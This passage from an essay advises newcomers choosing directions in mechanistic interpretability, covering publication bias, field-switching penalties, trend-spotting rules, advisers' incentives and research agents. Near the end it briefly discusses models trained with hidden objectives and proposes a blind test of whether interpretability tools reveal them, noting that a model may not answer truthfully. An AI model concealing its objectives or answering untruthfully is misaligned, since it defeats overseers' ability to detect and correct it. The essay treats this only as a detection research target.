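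3. Two years after each cohort ends, search for any resulting conference paper, preprint or forum post.
4. Ask each fellow what the project found, how long they spent on it, and whether they think the method or the attempt was at fault.
5. Compare publication rates for positive, negative and unclear results, counting papers and forum posts separately.

A fairly small study could detect a large gap between the publication rates of positive and negative projects. With 30 projects of each kind, published at the rates Franco and colleagues found, the estimated gap would be 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 63. A study of that size could not distinguish a 15-point gap from chance; that would require several hundred projects.

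The main danger is that fellows who failed and left the field would be the least likely to reply. Plans written halfway through a fellowship also miss ideas that people dropped in the first few weeks. Grant applications would include some of those, if funders agreed to share them. Neither source would cover work inside Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which only those companies could count.

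## What the record implies for a newcomer choosing a direction

A newcomer can join a growing direction or look for one that others have missed. The better choice depends largely on how long the project will last.

### Help and competition

In a growing direction, other people have already done much of the preparation. By mid-2024, someone starting on SAEs could download trained dictionaries, work through programming exercises and choose from a public list of project ideas. Mentors are easier to find too. In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) reports that trainees who are completely new to the field often publish a paper at a leading conference within a few months. These trainees had won places on a selective programme, so most beginners will probably progress more slowly.

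People who join early can also become senior quickly. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that in a fast-growing field "you can become one of the most experienced people extremely fast", and attributed much of this success to luck and timing. But interviewers rarely talk to people who joined a direction that stayed small, so such stories make early entry look safer than it is.

Jobs are a weaker reason to join. A popular direction has more posts but also more applicants.

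The case against joining a popular direction is that other people are probably working on the same idea. Someone who began a three-month project on a better SAE in late April 2024 would have seen three new designs come out before finishing. The standard benchmark also often failed to detect minor improvements.

Losing a race to publish may hurt researchers less than people fear. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied teams racing to work out the same protein structures. The losers' papers received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners', and most losers still published. But a second team's protein structure is useful because it confirms the first team's result. A second, nearly identical SAE design is harder to publish, so losing a race could do more harm in interpretability.

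For a three-month project, getting help matters more than avoiding competition. The main benefits are skills, a public write-up and a supervisor who can write a reference, and a newcomer can get all three from a modest result in a busy area. Competition matters more if the project's only selling point is being first.

For a doctorate, crowding matters more. Google DeepMind decided to cut back its research on SAEs 27 months after Conjecture's first report on them, while a doctorate often takes four years or more. A student who in 2023 had planned a whole thesis around improving SAE designs would have seen leading researchers lose interest halfway through. A safer choice is a question that would still be worth studying if the methods changed, such as how to find information that a model represents internally but does not output. Researchers have studied that question with probes, SAEs and natural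 language autoencoders.

### Evidence from the wider study of science

Researchers who change subject are usually less likely to write a highly cited paper. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those its author had cited before. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the most cited 5%, compared with 2.2% of the most distant. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, and the penalty appeared across fields and career stages and grew over time.

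The penalty for changing fields applied even in a popular subject. According to Nature Asia, COVID-19 research generally had a high impact because so many people wanted the information, but the impact was much lower for researchers whose earlier work was further from the subject.

These are correlations. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of the study, suggests other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Researchers may also be more likely to change direction when their earlier work is going badly.

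Changing direction within interpretability is a much smaller move than those that carry the largest penalties. Someone who switches from SAEs to probes keeps the same models, software and conferences, and so keeps much more than someone who switches from physics to interpretability. For a newcomer, the decision to enter the field therefore matters more than which direction to try first.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a similar penalty in admissions to doctoral programmes, before applicants had much expertise or reputation to lose. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline. Those applicants may simply have been better prepared, but the result is a good reason for a physicist to do a short project with an interpretability researcher before applying. Applicants who changed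 discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional success.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found a different problem in very large fields. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects that published many papers a year, the same papers remained the most cited, and researchers struggled to get published, read or cited unless they referred to work that was already widely cited. New ideas could not gain field-wide attention by spreading gradually. Chu and Evans acknowledge that time rather than size might explain the pattern, since a field can grow because it has settled on a productive set of ideas.

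Mechanistic interpretability is a tiny field whose papers compete for attention at very large conferences. A newcomer with an unfamiliar idea will probably find more readers by testing it on a well-known problem, such as the indirect object circuit or Anthropic's model with a hidden objective. This helps explain why researchers use the same few test cases so often.

### A rule for spotting topics about to surge

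Khanbayov and Kurban offer a more systematic way to choose. Under the rule they tested, a topic is likely to surge if it meets four criteria.

- Recency: it first reached three papers a year within the last three years.
- Acceleration: its yearly count grew at least 2.5 times in one of the two most recent intervals.
- Spread: it appears at three or more of the five conferences.
- Size: it has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

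Khanbayov and Kurban applied the rule to 223 topics as they stood in 2022. They counted a topic as having surged if its yearly count in any year from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times its 2022 count.

| Status in 2022 | Surged | Did not surge | Share that surged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met all four criteria | 19 | 52 | 27% |
| Did not meet them all | 11 | 141 | 7% |
| All topics | 30 | 193 | 13.5% |

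The rule flagged 63% of the 30 topics that surged (its recall). Of the 71 topics it flagged, 27% surged (its precision), which is clearly better than the 13.5% expected from picking at random. But nearly three in four flagged topics did not surge. Federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level, and contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones, peaked at 2.1 times.

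Those figures look more like failures after adjusting for the growth of the conferences, which accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Contrastive learning therefore never gained much share of papers, and may have lost some. A topic whose paper count tripled by 2025 increased its share by only about a third.

The rule also missed the surge in interpretability, because the keyword was already in use before 2020 and so failed the recency criterion. The rule can therefore miss new activity under an old name, as it would with the recent revival of linear probes.

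The test was not completely blind. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they derived the criteria from five past successes. These included two that surged during the test period, large language models in 2023 and a method for representing 3D scenes in 2024.

Their advice to researchers also differs from the rule they tested. They replace the size criterion with "a clear foundational paper trail", which is harder to check, and recommend work on reasoning, AI agents, world models and retrieval-augmented generation. They present all of this as a way to narrow the options, not as a reliable forecast.

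Mechanistic interpretability met the tested criteria in 2025, with 100 papers. To surge by the same definition, it would have to reach 300 a year, the bottom of the range that Khanbayov and Kurban project for 2027. Only 27% of flagged topics surged in the earlier test, which allowed three years rather than two. Interpretability was growing unusually fast, so its chances may be better, but the rule's record does not justify treating 300 papers as the low estimate.

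A bigger problem for a newcomer is that the rule predicts growth in papers, not whether there is room for another researcher. The yearly counts of SAE papers in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey grew easily fast enough in 2024 to meet the acceleration criterion, and by October 2026 the count was 3.7 times its 2024 level. Someone who used those counts to predict a surge at the end of 2024, and joined then, would have been right about the growth but would have started about three months before Google DeepMind cut back its SAE work and just before papers on dictionary design stopped increasing.

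The rule is also slow, because measuring growth requires two yearly counts and conferences publish papers months after researchers do the work. A direction that began in the summer of 2026 may not qualify until 2027 or 2028, and by then others will probably have done the easiest projects.

### What advisers recommend and what they stand to gain

Nanda is probably the most influential adviser to newcomers in this field, and has told many of them to consider working elsewhere. In a July 2025 interview, Nanda told Robert Wiblin that people should expect mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed", because its puzzles are attractive and it has better teaching materials than other parts of AI safety. Nanda said that someone who is indifferent between areas "should probably go to a more neglected subfield", and mentioned AI control, which Redwood had moved to, and the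 study of models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

The headcounts offer limited support for this. Arb Research estimated that 5–50 full-time equivalents worked on control in 2025, compared with 100–200 on reverse engineering alone. But Nanda also thought that many people in AI safety put too much weight on neglectedness and overestimate how easily researchers can move between areas. By this account, Nanda would be much less effective in another field. Motivation also matters, particularly for doctoral students, who have to keep going for years.

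Two months later, in a guide for newcomers, Nanda warned about fads, which attract many people for a year or so before the field moves on. Nanda's examples were small models trained on algorithmic tasks, circuits made of attention heads, and minor improvements to SAEs. Nanda still encouraged work on attribution graphs, on substantially different ways to decompose a model, and on models that reason at length, which Nanda said the field was "neglecting".

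Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind and supervises trainees, has an obvious stake in this advice, since more interest in the recommended topics means more people extending that team's work. Many of the guide's links are also to Nanda's own papers, as Nanda acknowledges. The warnings are more convincing than the recommendations because the fads include Nanda's own work, and telling people that a field is oversubscribed is unlikely to recruit them.

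The advice also goes out of date. In a 2025 call for trainees, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda noted that his interests had changed "a fair bit" since some earlier work. By July 2026, he was calling the "psychology" of language models increasingly important and urging people who want to understand every detail to be more realistic, according to quotations Buteau collected in *Lessons from Neel Nanda*. This fits the pragmatic strategy of the previous December. The Google DeepMind team advised other researchers to start a focused project from an account of how it could help, and an exploratory one from a setting likely to be useful whatever turns up. The team would benefit if others adopted its approach, because it could use the results and test models they produced.

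Lee Sharkey gives different advice. On MATS's page for applicants, *Lee Sharkey*, he describes methods like stochastic parameter decomposition as the most likely to overcome the problems of dictionary learning, and asks that trainees' projects at least draw on its ideas. He co-invented the method, so he has a large stake in its success. The direction is small, and a trainee who joins it can learn from one of its inventors which questions are open and which attempts have failed. But if Sharkey changes subject, the trainee may have few other people to ask for supervision or a reference.

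AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked safety ideas and prototypes them, recommends neglected work most explicitly. Arb Research lists this approach as a separate research direction, with about 15 full-time equivalents and funding from AE Studio. The company would gain reputation by showing that others missed something. Its approach is sensible for a group that can absorb many failed prototypes, but a student with time for one project needs more reason to choose an idea than its neglect, because some ideas are neglected after several people tried them and never published the failure.

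None of these advisers can know what suits a particular newcomer. In a comment on the guide, Nanda recommended trying a small project over a weekend and warned newcomers against searching so long for the best direction that they never start.

### How AI research agents change the choice

By 2026, AI agents could carry out many of the projects a beginner would once have started with. Researchers have been automating parts of interpretability for years because, according to Barez and colleagues, they assume that human analysis is the bottleneck. Early systems described one neuron or feature at a time, and newer ones also choose the experiments.

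Wang and colleagues' system, Mechanist, divides the work among four agents. One proposes a hypothesis, another designs and runs the experiment, a third checks the data and repeats the test with other models or methods, and the fourth decides what to revise. The agents can use a library of 32 interpretability methods. Wang and colleagues found Mechanist more reliable than the coding agent Claude Code and an earlier AI-scientist system in attempts to reproduce 16 existing papers.

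One of its own investigations resembles a good student project. Language models sometimes confuse a fact with someone's mistaken belief about it. If James wrongly thinks a match is in Los Angeles, a model may give that as the real location, or may give the real location when asked what James thinks. In the small model Pythia-1B, the agents found that disabling one attention head cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on questions about the facts from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on the belief questions rose to 100%. Separate parts of the model therefore seem to handle the two tasks.

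Wang and colleagues built the system and chose which four investigations to present, so these are not typical results. Humans also set the objectives and the standards for success. But because an agent can find and test such heads, locating the heads for a given task is a poor choice for a three-month project.

Agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) could design comparisons that ruled out misleading SAE features, but they frequently misread the results. The benchmark gave agents a concept and a dictionary of more than 131,000 features from Gemma 2 9B. The agents had to write contrasting texts, compare activations and choose the feature that best matched the concept. The score gave equal weight to how highly the chosen feature ranked, how selectively it responded to the concept, and whether steering with it had the right effect.

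Researchers also have trouble checking agents' explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, agents analysed circuits one component at a time, and their explanations often seemed to agree with those of human experts. This agreement is a poor test because the experts' explanations are imperfect and a model may have memorised published ones. The paper proposes a measure that needs no human explanation, but describes it as only an initial step.

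Agents help newcomers as well as compete with them. In 2025 Nanda thought that language models sped up beginners more than experts because they explain things well, and suspected the models were why the latest group of trainees had been notably more productive. Interpretability also needs relatively little computing power, so cheap research labour could speed it up more than it speeds up research that requires training large models. But every other newcomer has the same help. When a paper leaves an obvious follow-up, many people can now ask an agent to try it the same week, so directions probably become crowded sooner than SAEs did.

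This makes routine applications of known methods less valuable, and makes it more useful to choose good questions, build tests with known answers and catch mistaken conclusions. Checking agents' work is a promising subject for a three-month project, but a riskier one for a doctoral thesis, because agents may learn to interpret their measurements correctly well before the thesis is finished. A thesis that is valuable only because of agents' current weaknesses could become obsolete as quickly as one on SAE designs.

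### Checks for the first week

A week is about 8% of a three-month project, so the checks have to be quick.

1. Write down the question without naming the method. If that is impossible, the project probably depends on the method staying popular.
2. List the newest papers and posts, and note which of the original paper's weaknesses they address.
3. Run the simplest baseline on a small example.
4. Ask the founders what they tried, what failed and what they have stopped doing. Ask a recent newcomer the same questions.
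5. Give the project description to an AI agent for a day and check its work by hand.
6. Find one person who would use the result, and decide which result would end the project.

For example, with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, a suitable question that does not mention the lens would be whether an outsider can discover what a model uses in its reasoning but leaves out of its output.

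The second check rules out the two most obvious projects, which are reducing the lens's noise in early layers and extending it to concepts of more than one token. By late October, posts by Nanda and collaborators had introduced the R-lens, which changes the backward pass so that fewer errors build up, giving clearer results in early layers. Another paper had already addressed the longer concepts. Nanda and collaborators had also released WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions for testing such tools, so this direction had a broad benchmark within about four months, compared with fourteen for SAEs.

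Another weakness looks more promising to work on. Anthropic's researchers knew which words to look for when they tried the lens on the model with a hidden objective. A newcomer could test whether people who don't know the objective can work it out using the lens, and whether they do better than people using simpler tools. The newcomer should first check whether WorkspaceBench already includes such a test.

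For the baseline, the newcomer could take 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas and count how often the unspoken state appears among each lens's top 25 words. The logit lens is the natural comparison because it needs no extra training. The newcomer should choose the layer using separate questions, and also count how often "Texas" appears when the city is in another state. If the Jacobian lens found the state 60 times and the logit lens 55 times, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −9 to 19 percentage points, treating the results as separate samples. In that case, 100 questions would be too few to show that the newer lens is better. A simpler baseline is to ask the model which state Dallas is in. A lens is more useful when asking doesn't produce a truthful answer, which is another reason to prefer the test with hidden objectives.

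The newcomer should ask Anthropic's researchers whether they have tried a blind test, and ask Nanda's collaborators which uses of the lens they gave up on, because these founders' answers could change the plan. If either group is about to publish the same test, joining it would be better than competing with it.

An agent can then repeat the small experiment from the published description. If it gets the right answer and interprets it correctly, running the lens on more models is not enough for a three-month project. The blind test might still be enough, because someone has to prepare models with different hidden objectives, recruit people who don't know those objectives and make the comparison fair. A reasonable stopping rule is to drop the lens if, after the first five models, people using it identify no more objectives than people who can only talk to the model. Five models are too few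 to prove that the lens is useless, but a newcomer who stops there would still have eleven weeks to try something else.
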